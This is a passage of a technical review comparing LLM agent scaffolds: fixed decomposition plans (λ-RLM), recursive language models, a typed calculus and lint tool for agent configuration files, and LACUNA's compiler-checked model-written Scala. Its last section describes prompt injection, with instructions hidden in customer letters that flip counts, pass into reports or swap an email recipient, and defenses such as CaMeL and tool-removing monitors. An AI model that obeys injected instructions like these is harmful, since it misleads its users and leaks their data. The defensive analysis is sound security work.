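$\nu_t$ is the confidence, as a percentage, that the model states at step $t$, and $\text{Len}(p)$ is the number of tokens the model generated. The score is never positive, and the program with the score closest to zero is chosen. A run with two steps at 90% confidence each and 1,000 tokens in total scores about −211, so it is chosen over a run with one step at 50% and 400 tokens, which scores about −277.

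As the formulas are written, this score rarely matters. All the programs it compares gave the same answer, so it can change the result only if several answers tie for first place. Yet Alizadeh and colleagues found that the full method did better than voting alone. Either ties were common, which is possible with eight attempts at hard questions, or the software differs from the formulas.

With GPT-5, selection raised scores by 5 to 12.5 points over single runs on the three main benchmarks. Programs that made no sub-calls got the best results on CodeQA (74.1) and BrowseComp-Plus (94.6). Selection also helped on questions about dialogues and documents, where ordinary RLMs were weaker.

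Voting among model-written programs can correct an error in the plan, which voting among leaf answers can't. If a developer's plan is wrong for the task, every run of λ-RLM that uses it will repeat the mistake. Eight model-written programs may each split the text differently, so the others can outvote a bad split. This requires eight runs instead of one, and a reviewer has to read eight programs.

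### How far can a fixed library adapt?

Developers can add combinators. This one would cover much of the bug search:

```
follow(0, state)     = state
follow(b + 1, state) = if done(state) then state
                       else follow(b, step(state))
```

In `step`, the model picks one action from a list, such as opening a definition, searching for a name or returning to an earlier point, and ordinary code carries it out. The state records what the model has read so far. The search ends after at most $b$ steps if each step ends, so the company still knows the maximum number of calls. But within that limit, the model again chooses the control flow. `follow` is a tool-using agent with a step limit, and a reviewer who reads the program in advance can tell which actions are possible but not which ones the model will take.

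Other adaptations give up less. A library can include a SPLIT that cuts between functions, and it can choose the size of the pieces by experiment. Xu and colleagues tried each size on a few documents and kept the best. For Llama-3.1-70B on one question-answering task, testing three documents per size selected pieces of 2,000 tokens, which scored 0.55. Testing five selected pieces of 16,000 tokens, which scored 0.63, the same as a full search. λ-RLM's planner tends to choose pieces that nearly fill the context window. With a window of 128,000 tokens, such pieces would have been far larger than the best size in these tests.

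Many of the programs that models learn would also fit in a library. Of the eight that Claude Opus 5.5 proposed, five are mainly variations on split, map and reduce. For OOLONG-Real, the program extracts events from each part of a transcript and counts them. For CorpusQA, it works out the layout of the tables from a sample, extracts rows from each report, keeps the newest figure for each month and calculates the statistic. The other three are less regular:

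- For BrowseComp-Plus, the program searches for the clues, extracts names from the results and searches again for those names.
- For LooGLE-v2, it first finds out whether the source is a set of financial filings, a code repository, an event log or two versions of some files, then branches.
- For LongReason, it finds the relevant paragraphs and gives them all to one call.

None of the eight outlines contains an open-ended loop of model calls. A developer could turn each into a fixed plan, although the real runs also involved details the outlines omit, such as parsing an unfamiliar file format.

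Weak models have the most to gain from such plans. λ-RLM's advantage was largest with them, and training doesn't fully replace the plans. On the eight harder benchmarks, reinforcement learning on short tasks only brought Qwen3-30B-A3B's RLM score back to about the level of its direct calls (22.3 against 22.6), and the model delegated in 36% of its runs, down from 50%. Training with the artificial tasks brought the RLM score to 25.0.

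### The decomposition or its author?

Much of the gain seems to come from how a scaffold divides and executes the work, regardless of who writes the program. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on nested problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1), calculated modulo 10. One kind of model had every earlier step in its context. The other solved each inner problem in a fresh context and passed back only the answer. When the test problems resembled the training problems, the first kind matched the second once it had enough data. On traces only modestly longer than those in training, the first kind's accuracy collapsed, while the second kind stayed accurate. A model with every earlier step in context can learn a shortcut, such as copying an inner value that happened to equal the final answer in training. The experiments used no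 REPL, only markers that open and close a sub-problem. A leaf call in λ-RLM has the same protection against shortcuts because it receives only its own piece.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured the effect of writing code separately from the effect of running it. Six models attempted 40 kinds of algorithmic problem, such as sorting and finding paths. They got 17.2% right when they reasoned in ordinary language, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked through it in their own reasoning, and 48.8% when Python ran the same programs. So writing code helped only when a computer executed it, and a fixed program has that benefit too. But the models wrote these programs themselves, and to replace those programs a developer would have needed a suitable plan for each of the 40 kinds of problem.

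The choice of program also matters. In the OOLONG training runs of Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, the accuracy of individual labels on the long lists rose only from 81.7% to 83.7%, so most of the improvement must have come from the code around the sub-calls. SRLM's gains also support this, since the model stayed the same and only the selected program differed. Both results show that a good program beats a poor one, but an expert could have written the good one if the task was foreseeable.

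A direct test would run the eight learned programs as fixed plans, with Qwen3.8-27B answering the sub-calls, and compare them with RLM-27B. If the fixed plans did as well, training would mainly be a way of discovering plans. If RLM-27B did better, the difference would measure the value of adapting during the run.

One of the paper's experiments comes close to testing this question. RLM-27B had to solve chains of four tasks, each of which became visible only after it had solved the one before. In a single session it completed 55.2% of the chains. A prompt telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh RLM lowered this to 47.2%. The drop occurred at the first task, which it solved in 1,664 of 2,000 chains with the prompt and 1,914 without it. After further training on handing over tasks, it completed 77.5% of the chains. A developer could instead write the handover as a short loop that starts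 a new RLM for every task, so the model wouldn't need instructions about it. RLM-27B solved 97.5% of these tasks individually, so if the tasks are independent, such a loop should complete about 90% of the chains. The model would still write its own code within each task, where the right steps are hard to foresee, and the loop would control only the handover, which is always the same.

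## Can agent configurations be type-checked before they run?

Many developers describe an agent in a configuration file instead of writing a fixed program or a scaffold for model-written code. The file names a model, a prompt, some tools and a step limit, and a framework such as LangGraph or CrewAI supplies the control flow. In *λ_A*, Qin Liu of Nanjing University treats these files as programs in a typed lambda calculus with extra constructs for model calls, tools and loops. A checker can then find some mistakes before the agent runs, such as a loop with no exit. But the types reveal little about what the agent does, and part of the control logic is often outside the file.

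### From a configuration to a term

The calculus has eleven constructs, and these six matter most for agents:

| Construct | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `lam p θ` | `Str → Str` | calls the model θ with the system prompt p |
| `tool[f]` | `A → B` | calls an outside function f |
| `fix_n e` | `T → T` | repeats the step e at most n times |
| `case e of {…}` | `A → B` | picks a branch according to a label |
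| `guard e P` | narrows the result type of e | stops with an error if the result fails the test P |
| `mem e σ` | same as e | gives e a store σ that keeps data between steps |

`Str` is the type of strings, like `Text` in the earlier examples. The other constructs cover ordinary functions, composition, conditionals, pairs and random choice.

A ReAct agent alternates between calling the model and running the tool that the model asked for. This configuration for the bus company follows the pattern of the main example in *λ_A*:

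```
type: react
model: {name: qwen3-max, temperature: 0.7}
systemPrompt: Answer questions about the letters
maxSteps: 20
tools: [search, fetch, terminate]
memory: {size: 20}
```

As a term, it looks like this:

```
mem (fix_20 (λself.
       lam prompt qwen3-max »
       case parse of
         search    => tool[search] » self
         fetch     => tool[fetch] » self
         terminate => id)) store
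```

The operator » passes the result on its left to the function on its right, and `id` returns its input unchanged. Suppose the company asks which route the singing driver works on. The model replies with a request to search for "singing", `parse` turns this reply into the label `search`, and the tool returns the matching letters. Then `self` starts the next step with 19 steps left. When the model replies with `terminate`, `id` returns that reply and the loop ends. Without the `terminate` branch, every branch would lead back to `self`, and the agent would always use all 20 steps.

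The function `parse` fixes a type error in Qin Liu's term, which passes the model's reply straight to `case`. The typing rule for `case` requires a label, but the model returns a string. The omission is easy to fix because the paper's step-by-step description of a ReAct loop includes parsing. But `parse` must return a listed label for every possible reply. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, the program needs a fourth label and a branch to handle it.

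### Type safety and termination

Qin Liu's two main theorems prove type safety and termination. Type safety means that a well-typed term either produces a value of its type or stops at a guard whose test failed. Its proof combines progress, which means that an unfinished, well-typed term can always take another step unless a guard has failed, with preservation, which means that each step keeps the term's type. The termination theorem limits `fix_n` to $n$ unfoldings, provided that every model call and tool call returns. λ-RLM's termination proof also assumes that model calls return. In Liu's system, a tool that waits forever for a web server also violates this assumption.

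The theory in *λ_A* covers only models at temperature 0, where the same prompt is supposed to give the same reply, but the paper's example uses a temperature of 0.7. The higher temperature makes little difference to the two theorems, because any reply is still a string and the counter still falls. It matters more for the paper's algebra of pipelines, which treats two pipelines as interchangeable if they return the same output for every input.

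It's unclear how much of this Coq has checked. The abstract describes 1,519 lines with 42 theorems and no gaps. The discussion section describes 1,567 lines with 43 finished proofs and five "admitted" statements, which Coq accepts without proof. Two of the five concern preservation. One is about the types of `case` branches, and the other extends the result from one step to many. Coq would still accept a proof of type safety built on them, but the proof would be incomplete. The two sets of figures may come from different stages of the work. Qin Liu plans to release the files on publication, which would settle the question.

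The discussion lists progress, type safety and termination among the fully proved results, but not the cost bound or the theorem about the error-checking tool. The translation from configuration files to terms has no proof, since the files have no formal semantics to compare the terms with.

### Steps, calls and prices

The bound of $n$ unfoldings depends on a condition that the typing rules don't enforce: each step may call `self` at most once. The translated ReAct agent meets it, because only one branch runs. But a step could also cut a document in half and call `self` on both halves, as λ-RLM does. If $U(n)$ is the number of unfoldings, then

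$$U(0) = 0, \qquad U(n) = 1 + 2\,U(n-1), \qquad \text{so}\quad U(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

For $n = 20$, that is 1,048,575 unfoldings instead of 20. At one cent per model call, the worst case costs about $10,500 instead of 20 cents. The program still halts, because every call to `self` has a lower counter. A linear type, which limits how often a program may use a value, could enforce the missing condition. Nested loops also multiply the number of steps, so if each of 20 steps contains another loop of 20 steps, the inner step can run 400 times.

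The cost theorem in *λ_A* gives a maximum cost by multiplying the number of steps by the price of the most expensive call. For 20 steps at one cent per call, Qin Liu gets a maximum of $0.20. But the proof counts one call per step, while a ReAct step makes a model call and then usually a tool call, so $0.20 is right only if the tools are free. The paper's evaluation section counts both calls and gives a maximum of $0.40.

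The same section compares the bound with five actual runs, all of which stayed within it. For example, a research agent with a limit of 20 steps made 15 calls out of a possible 40. These were ordinary runs, so they don't show whether the bound holds in the worst case.

The price per call also needs a cap. In a typical ReAct agent, each step adds text to the history. If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the twentieth prompt has 39,000. The developer has to base the cap on the last call rather than a typical one.

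### When the steps run out

Qin Liu defines `fix_0`, a loop with no steps left, in two ways. In the paper's overview, it is stuck and produces no value. In the formal rules, it returns its input unchanged. The theorems require the second definition, because under the first a well-typed program could get stuck somewhere other than at a guard.

The second meaning makes the theorem true but the agent harder to trust. If the bus company's agent uses its last step for a search, the loop returns the search results as if they were the answer, and they have the right type because they are a string. LangGraph instead raises an error when an agent reaches its step limit, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*.

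A result type that allows for failure, such as `Str + Unit`, would force the developer to handle this case. λ_A has no such loop because its typing rule requires a loop's input and output to have the same type, which also allows `fix_0` to return its input.

### String in, string out

Almost every agent in *λ_A* has the type `Str → Str`. Qin Liu defends this on the grounds that models and tools exchange text anyway. The type checker can still reject a program that passes a string where a label or a pair is required. But suppose a pipeline translates a passenger's letter, checks whether the passenger deserves a refund, and pays it. If all three functions have type `Str → Str`, the checker also accepts a version that pays before checking.

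The calculus as defined also has no list type, so it can't express the company's letter-counting program, which uses MAP, FILTER and REDUCE. One of the paper's demonstrations uses MAP, so the software goes beyond the published grammar.

Guards can check some of a reply's content. For example, a guard could accept only "yes" or "no" as a verdict on a letter. But a guard checks the reply only during the run, and it would still accept an incorrect "yes".

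Other languages describe more of an agent's behaviour. *Lean4Agent* (2026) checks conditions that should hold before and after each step of a workflow, assuming the model does what each step requires. *Concordat* (2026) treats the permitted order of steps as part of an agent's type and enforces it by changing which actions the model can choose on each turn. In tests where simulated airline customers pressured the agent, a standard GPT-4.1 agent broke a rule about asking for confirmation in 26% of tasks. The Concordat agent never broke it and completed about as many tasks. Parameter and return types leave out the actions an agent takes, such as calling a model or requesting an outside operation, so *ETAS* (2026) extends types to cover them.

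### Errors in 835 configurations

Qin Liu also built a lint tool, which checks a file for mistakes without running it, and tried it on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. The tool reported at least one error in 786 of them (94.1%). *λ_A* calls these configurations structurally incomplete, meaning that the file alone isn't a complete term. Many may still work, because the missing part can be in Python code or the framework's defaults.

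To find out how often this happens, Qin Liu sampled 50 reports from outside CrewAI and looked for the missing settings in the repositories:

| Report | Configurations with this error | Sampled reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| no `terminate` tool | 483 | none sampled |
| empty system prompt | 282 | 11 of 28 |
| no model | 51 | 6 of 8 |
| problem with the step limit | 1 | 10 of 14 |

Of the 50 reports, 27 (54%) were right. In the other 23, the setting was in Python code or an environment variable. The sample has 14 reports about step limits although the study found only one such error, so the sample must have included milder warnings. It has no reports about a missing `terminate` tool, the most common error, so a developer can't use the 54% to judge how far to trust the rule that checks for it.

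A later version of the tool kept 88 of the 483 missing `terminate` tools as errors. It downgraded 95 to warnings because the file set a step limit, and 300 to notes because the framework stops the agent itself. Qin Liu doesn't recalculate the 94.1%. If the table covers every type of error, only 282 to 422 configurations (34% to 51%) would still have an error.

The paper also states a theorem that every reported error is a real defect. For an empty system prompt, it argues that the model's output becomes as random as possible. This doesn't follow from the rules of the calculus, and in practice the user's question still reaches the model. A corollary states that nothing inside a framework can compensate for these errors, which is hard to reconcile with 17 of 28 reports being wrong.

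The tool did better in a controlled test, in which Qin Liu removed or broke settings in ten working configurations. It found all 42 faults and raised no false alarms on the originals. So it can reliably detect that a setting is missing from a file, but it can't determine whether the agent itself lacks that setting.

### Control logic in two places

Qin Liu then extended the tool to read the Python code in the same repository and look for settings such as a prompt assigned to a variable. This removed 22 of the 23 false reports, so 27 of the remaining 28 were right (96%). In a second sample of 175 reports, 75 of them from CrewAI, the share of correct reports rose from 51% to 100%, although the tool dropped one correct report. *λ_A* describes manual checks only for the first sample.

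Splitting a configuration's meaning between YAML, the format of the configuration files, and Python is normal in CrewAI, where developers define tools in Python by design, but how often it happens elsewhere is uncertain. Since 46% of the reports in the first sample were false, Qin Liu concludes that nearly half of production configurations are split this way. But that is a share of reports, not of configurations, and the second sample doesn't support the conclusion. Only 5% of the CrewAI reports in that sample were correct from the YAML file alone, which leaves about 86 correct reports among the other 100. That is far above the 54% in the first sample, which also excluded CrewAI. The overall rates of correct reports, 54% and 51%, are close only because the second sample mixes two very different groups.

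The split removes much of the benefit of having a program to review before the run. If the bus company's step limit is in the YAML file, its prompt in Python and its model name in an environment variable, a reviewer has to read all three to know what the agent will do. The environment variable may also differ between the test machine and the live system. Developers can avoid this by keeping the whole control program in one typed file or by using a checker that reads the entire project.

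Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. Their tool, IAL-Scan, scans Python projects for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. In one project, the loop was in a wrapper around the model. It continued as long as the model returned tool calls, and the history grew each time. The code contained a `break`, but it exited only the inner loop. A configuration file wouldn't show any of this. A limit elsewhere in the project doesn't help unless it covers the loop that repeats.

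IAL-Scan reported 74 such loops in 6,549 repositories, and Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (0.7% of the repositories). By contrast, λ_A's lint tool still reported no way to stop in 88 of 835 configurations (11%). The rates aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and IAL-Scan may miss loops, but the gap is another reason not to treat incomplete configurations as broken agents.

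A checker can also work from the finished workflow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the graph of steps from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's ADK and checks, for example, whether every step can reach an exit. In the paper's example, a developer adds a step that drafts a reply to an email but forgets to connect it to the step that sends it. Agentproof reports the dead end and the path that leads there. λ_A's types would allow the same mistake, because a draft and a finished answer are both strings. Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had built themselves, so their defect rates don't show how common such mistakes are.

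### Do the frameworks fit inside λ_A?

Qin Liu argues that five kinds of framework are fragments of the same calculus. In LangGraph, steps become functions, conditional edges become `case`, and cycles become `fix_n`. A sequence of CrewAI agents becomes a composition. An AutoGen group chat is a bounded loop around a `case` that picks the next speaker. Agents built with OpenAI's SDK need little more than `lam` and `tool`, and Dify's visual workflows translate step by step.

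The translations are plausible and could let developers write one set of checks for several frameworks, but there is little evidence that translated agents behave like the originals. *λ_A* cites 125 tests, all of which passed. Sixty test basic operations such as AND and adding one, and the rest test pipelines and custom functions in Qin Liu's own software. The tests compare their results with λ_A's predictions, and the paper describes none that runs the same agent in LangGraph or CrewAI.

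The number of real configurations behind each translation is also doubtful. The paper reports 54 for Dify, but its breakdown of the 835 files has no Dify category. The breakdown lists 45 "multi-agent" files and 9 for Qin Liu's own software, which add up to 54.

The translations cover only configuration files, not the frameworks' Python interfaces, so they leave out much of LangGraph's control flow. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* shows an endless loop in which step a leads to step b and b leads back to a. The developer creates both connections with Python calls, so a translator that reads only YAML would miss the loop. A translator that detected it would still need a different rule for the last step, because LangGraph raises an error there and λ_A returns a string.

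A shared calculus also doesn't ensure that a check still holds after a developer moves an agent to another framework. *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (Banu, 2026) addresses this problem with certificates, which record a property and the evidence for it. Banu's compilers translated agent designs for five frameworks, and three types of certificate could still be verified in each. The certificates cover the structure around the model, such as when to switch to a stronger model, but not whether the model's answers are right.

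## Can the model write the program if a compiler checks it first?

λ_A's checker works on files that a developer wrote before the run. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, move the check into the run itself. In their system, the model writes its own control code, as in an RLM, but the compiler of the typed language Scala has to accept each piece of code before any of it runs. This stops many coding mistakes before they do harm, but it seems to make tasks harder for the model. In a customer-service test, the same model solved 76% of the tasks with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls.

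### A gap of known type

LACUNA adds one function to Scala:

```
def agent[T](task: String): T
```

Here `task` is a request in ordinary language and `T` is the type of value that the surrounding program needs. Programming-language researchers call such a gap a typed hole. Suppose the bus company's program keeps its letters in a variable `letters` and contains this line:

```
val total: Int = agent("How many letters complain about late buses?")
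```

When the run reaches the line, four things happen:

1. The scaffold sends the model the request, the expected type (`Int`), the source code around the gap, and the names and types of the variables it can use.
2. The model replies with Scala code.
3. The scaffold puts this code into the gap, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had typed it there.
4. If the compiler accepts the code, it runs and its value becomes `total`. If not, the scaffold adds the compiler's error messages to the prompt and the model tries again.

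The call raises an error after a set number of failed attempts (three in the paper's simplified version), and the surrounding program can catch that error. A variant called `agentSafe` returns either a value or the error messages, much like the `Nat + Unit` type suggested earlier for `judge`.

The model might fill the gap with this code:

```
letters.count(letter =>
  agent[Boolean]("Does this letter complain about a late bus? " + letter))
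```

An RLM could write the same loop, but here every inner call is another typed hole, which the model has to fill with a Scala expression of type `Boolean`. Its whole program for a letter may be just `true` or `false`. A reply of "partly" doesn't compile, and the model has to try again. But each of the 1,000 letters now needs a compiler run as well as a model call. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such loops are expensive.

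Typed languages don't normally allow any of this, because the compiler translates a program once and the names of local variables are gone by the time the program runs. Zhao and colleagues changed the Scala compiler so that it saves the variables, the expected type and the surrounding source text at every `agent` call. While the program runs, the scaffold starts the same compiler again with the same settings.

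In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) built a very similar function in Haskell, where the developer lists the definitions that the model may use. Pydantic's *Type Checking* describes a weaker version for Python, in which Monty, a sandbox for model-written code, can block code that fails a type check and return the errors for a retry. The check is off by default, and code that passes may still crash, for example because the checker recognizes some modules that the sandbox lacks.

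### All or nothing

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In an example from the *LACUNA* paper, a variable called `balance` holds 100. The program asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as an `Int`, and the model writes:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The first line is right, but the second produces the text "remaining: 50", which isn't an `Int`, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance stays at 100. If the model ends with `balance` instead on the retry, the account finishes at 50.

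Python would run the first line before the second failed, leaving the balance at 50. If the scaffold then asked for a corrected version and ran it, the balance would drop to 0.

This protection ends once the compiler accepts the code. Suppose the model subtracts 50 and then divides the balance by the number of account holders, which is 0. Both lines have the right types, so the deduction goes through before the division fails, and Zhao and colleagues describe no mechanism for undoing it. Accepted code could also change the balance and then make a nested `agent` call that runs out of retries. The compiler would also accept a deduction of the wrong amount, such as `balance -= 500`.

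### Loops and sub-agents from nested calls

Because the generated code can call `agent` again, a ReAct loop needs no separate machinery. Take the question of who manages the depot that runs the singing driver's route. λ-RLM's multi-hop plan was likely to fail here because it filters the documents before any model call has revealed the route. In LACUNA, with the question stored in `task`, the model could proceed like this:

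```
// round 1
val hits = search("singing driver")
agent[String](task + " Found: " + hits)

// round 2
val depots = search("depot for route 14")
agent[String](task + " Found: " + hits + depots)

// round 3
val staff = search("northern depot manager")
agent[String](task + " Found: " + hits + depots + staff)

// round 4
"Maria Lopez"
```

The model writes each round after the previous search has returned, so it can learn about route 14 in round 1 and search for it in round 2. Each of the first three rounds ends with a call for the next one, and all of them have the type `String`. The answer from round 4 therefore passes back unchanged through the earlier calls as the answer to the original request.

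Parallel sub-agents are an ordinary MAP whose items run at the same time:

```
val summaries = routes.par.map(route =>
  agent[String]("Summarize the complaints about " + route))
agent[String]("Write a report from these: " + summaries)
```

By default, each sub-agent can use all the variables visible where it is called. To isolate a sub-agent, a developer can put its call in a separate function, where it can use only the request and definitions shared across the file.

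### Which coding failures does this prevent?

Some of the RLM failures in Zhang and colleagues' runs couldn't happen here. The last line's value is the answer, so the model has no ending convention like `FINAL_VAR` to misuse. If the program expects a list of pairs, it can't receive a plan written in prose. The compiler also rejects code with a misspelled variable name before the program makes any model calls.

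The compiler would miss other failures. It would accept a loop that makes hundreds of calls when ten would be enough, or one that stops after the first 1,000 of 3,182 questions. When the expected type is `String`, it would also accept a plan in place of an answer. Zhao and colleagues used `agent[String]` for their search benchmark, so the compiler checked how the code used the search tools but required only that the answer be a string.

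### Tests of the checker and a search benchmark

Zhao and colleagues first tested the checker without a model. They wrote about 400 test cases, each combining a program with code to fill its gap. Some of that code was correct, and some contained mistakes that agents commonly make. LACUNA passed every test, which is good evidence that the software works as designed, but the tests didn't measure how often models write code that compiles.

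They then ran LACUNA on all 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Instead of the 1,000 documents per question in the RLM experiment, the agent had to search a shared collection of about 100,000:

| Model | Correct answers | Retries per question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.1% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26.2% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.2% | 0.5 |

With DeepSeek, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code, and two-thirds of the questions needed no retry. The average question took 5.9 rounds and 15.5 searches.

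Zhao and colleagues conclude that the type checks didn't reduce accuracy, but they never ran these models without the checks. Results from other scaffolds suggest that 27.1% is low. In Tevatron's published results, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, reached 34.6% with the same retrieval model and judge. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports 70.1% for GPT-5.

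*Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, using the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model scored 54.9% when it could only write search queries and 57.7% when it called individual search tools. The model version, retrieval model and judge all differed from LACUNA's, so the gap can't be attributed to LACUNA alone. LACUNA's ten-minute limit per question may also have cut some searches short.

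### The cost of writing typed code

The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench does allow a direct comparison. An agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change orders, rebook flights or fix phone problems. Zhao and colleagues ran each of the 392 tasks once with LACUNA and compared the results with the benchmark's own tool-calling agent:

| Tasks solved (%) | DeepSeek V4 Flash, tool calls | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tool calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA |
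|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 43.9 |
| Airline | 75.5 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| Telecom | 100.0 | 88.6 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4 | 83.3 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| Overall | 90.0 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 29.1 |

The paper calls DeepSeek's result "on par" with tool calling, but the difference is about 55 tasks out of 392, far more than chance would explain. Gemini's overall loss of 4 points could be due to chance.

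DeepSeek lost the most on retail, 22 points. The compiler rejected 22.4% of its code there, and the average task needed 7.1 retries, each requiring another model call and compiler run. Zhao and colleagues explain that mistakes are more likely in code for a conversation because it has to combine tool results, earlier turns and the company's policy.

But rejected code probably isn't the main reason for the lower score. If each attempt failed independently 22.4% of the time, only about 1% of requests would fail three times in a row. Gemini lost 9 points on retail even though the compiler rejected only 3.2% of its code. Many of the lost tasks must have involved code that compiled and then did the wrong thing. One possible cause is that a tool-calling agent reads each result before choosing the next step, while a model writing a program with several tool calls has to decide in advance how to handle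 results it hasn't seen.

Gemini couldn't write Scala well enough in the telecom runs, and the compiler rejected 89% of its code. At that rate, about 70% of requests would fail three times in a row, and Zhao and colleagues report that most turns made no progress. Gemini scored almost as well as it did with tool calls, but only because it solved few telecom tasks that way either. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training, and expect fine-tuning to help.

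Typed Scala doesn't always hurt performance this much. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), from the same research group, kept a conventional agent loop and had the model write typed Scala in place of each tool call. On τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than with tool calls, averaged over ten runs per task. Only 0.3% to 7.9% of the code needed a retry. The LACUNA experiment used different models and turned reasoning off, which may hurt code more than single tool calls. Still, the contrast suggests that types do little harm, and that performance drops more when the model also has to write the loop.

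Earlier feedback might reduce retries. *Generative Compilation* (2026) points out that a compiler normally responds only after the model has finished the code, when an early mistake may already have spread. It proposes giving feedback while the model is still writing. A scaffold can also stop trying to repair code that keeps failing. The system in *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) allows a fixed number of repairs, then goes back to making one tool call at a time.

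### Comparison with a fixed plan

LACUNA and λ-RLM both use types, but they differ in most other respects:

| | λ-RLM | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the control flow? | the developer and the planner, after the model picks a task type | the model, in code it writes during the run |
| What is known before the run? | the plan, the approximate cost and, for most plans, the number of model calls | the available tools and the type of the answer |
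| What ends the run? | the text gets shorter with every split | a cap on nesting depth, plus time limits |
| What coding skill does the model need? | none | enough to write Scala that compiles |

Letting the model write the control flow can improve results. Qian and colleagues studied a search agent whose results always went through the same steps of filtering, ranking and extraction. Of the passages that supported the right answer and got as far as extraction, 42.7% never reached the model. They then let the model write short programs in restricted Python from five fixed operations, such as `retrieve`, `filter` and `rerank`. Success on BrowseComp-Plus rose by an average of 7.6 points across five models. Their design is close to a combinator library for which the model writes the plans.

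But if the model writes the plan, nobody can review it in advance. The compiler checks each program for type errors, but a person has to judge whether it answers the right question.

The type check doesn't ensure that the run ends, either, because Scala allows unrestricted recursion. Zhou and colleagues leave termination guarantees for their Haskell version to future work. LACUNA relies on a configurable cap on how deeply `agent` calls can be nested, which was 128 levels in the BrowseComp-Plus runs. If every piece of code made two nested calls, 128 levels would allow more than $10^{38}$ calls. The cap also wouldn't stop an endless `while` loop, which needs no nesting. The ten-minute limit would stop both the nested calls and the loop.

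Roy and colleagues criticized ordinary RLMs for their "hard requirement on coding ability". LACUNA's requirement is stricter, because Scala code with a type error doesn't run at all, while Python code with one may still do part of the job. The weak models that gained most from λ-RLM are therefore likely to have the most trouble with LACUNA.

A developer can combine the two approaches. Zhao and colleagues show three versions of a function that reviews a code change. The first is a single `agent` call, the second is ordinary code that selects the risky files and calls `agent` for each, and the third makes no `agent` calls. The bus company could use the second pattern for its count, with one `agent[Boolean]` call per letter and a depth cap that prevents further nesting. With at most three attempts per letter, 1,000 letters would take between 1,000 and 3,000 model calls. For questions like the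 one about the depot manager, the company could leave more of the program to the model and let it write the search.

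## Can types limit what an agent does with tools and data?

Types can limit which tools an agent uses and where its data goes, but only if the developer designs them for that purpose. As Zhao and colleagues point out in the LACUNA paper, ordinary types constrain the form of an action, not whether the agent is authorized to take it. For example, if a function `pay` has the type `Text × Nat → Text`, the compiler checks that the agent supplies an account and an amount, but accepts any values for them.

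An agent's authority matters most when it reads text from strangers. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anyone can send text to the bus company's model by writing to the company.

### What a fixed program already prevents

Instructions hidden in a letter can't add a step to the letter-counting program. The program has no function for sending email, and it turns every reply from the model into 1 or 0. Instructions in letter 612 can at most flip that letter's result, which changes the total by one.

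*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this arrangement. In its example, an agent collects the month's invoices, and a separate model call reads each file and returns only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can write a file that makes the model count it as an invoice, but could have achieved the same with a fake invoice.

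The protection is weaker when leaves are larger or return free text. λ-RLM might put 250 letters into one leaf, where a single letter could corrupt the count for all 250. If the leaves return summaries, an injected sentence can pass from a leaf into the call that merges the summaries, and then into the final report. It has the type `Text` at every step, so a type checker wouldn't reject it. If the program then emails the report to the manager, the attacker has written part of the email but can't change the recipient or send another email.

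λ-RLM also lets the model see the document slightly too early. The model picks the plan after reading the first 500 characters, so whoever wrote the first letter could influence the choice. None of the six plans uses outside tools, which limits the damage to a wrong answer. A scaffold that picked the plan from the user's question alone would avoid this problem.

Some agents need tools that an injected instruction could misuse. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares such an agent with a reference agent that runs the same fixed plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent couldn't leak. Dongol proves, with a proof checker, that the agent is secure if a monitor permanently removes every tool an injection could use before any untrusted text enters the model's context. The proof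 assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that when the model follows an injection doesn't depend on secrets.

The rule can block legitimate tasks. For example, an agent that has to answer an email loses the tool for answering once it has read the email. Dongol also points out that a monitor refusing every call would pass the security test, so developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

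### CaMeL: write the program first, read the data later

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets a model write the program only before any untrusted data comes in. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. One model writes the program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

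For a request to acknowledge letter 612, the program might be:

```
letter  = fetch(612)
address = ask_reader("Find the sender's email address", letter)
send(address, "We have received your complaint.")
```

The first model writes these lines without seeing the letter. Text in the letter can't add a fourth line, but it can make the second line return someone else's address. The interpreter records that `address` came from the letter, so a policy can forbid sending anything confidential to that address.

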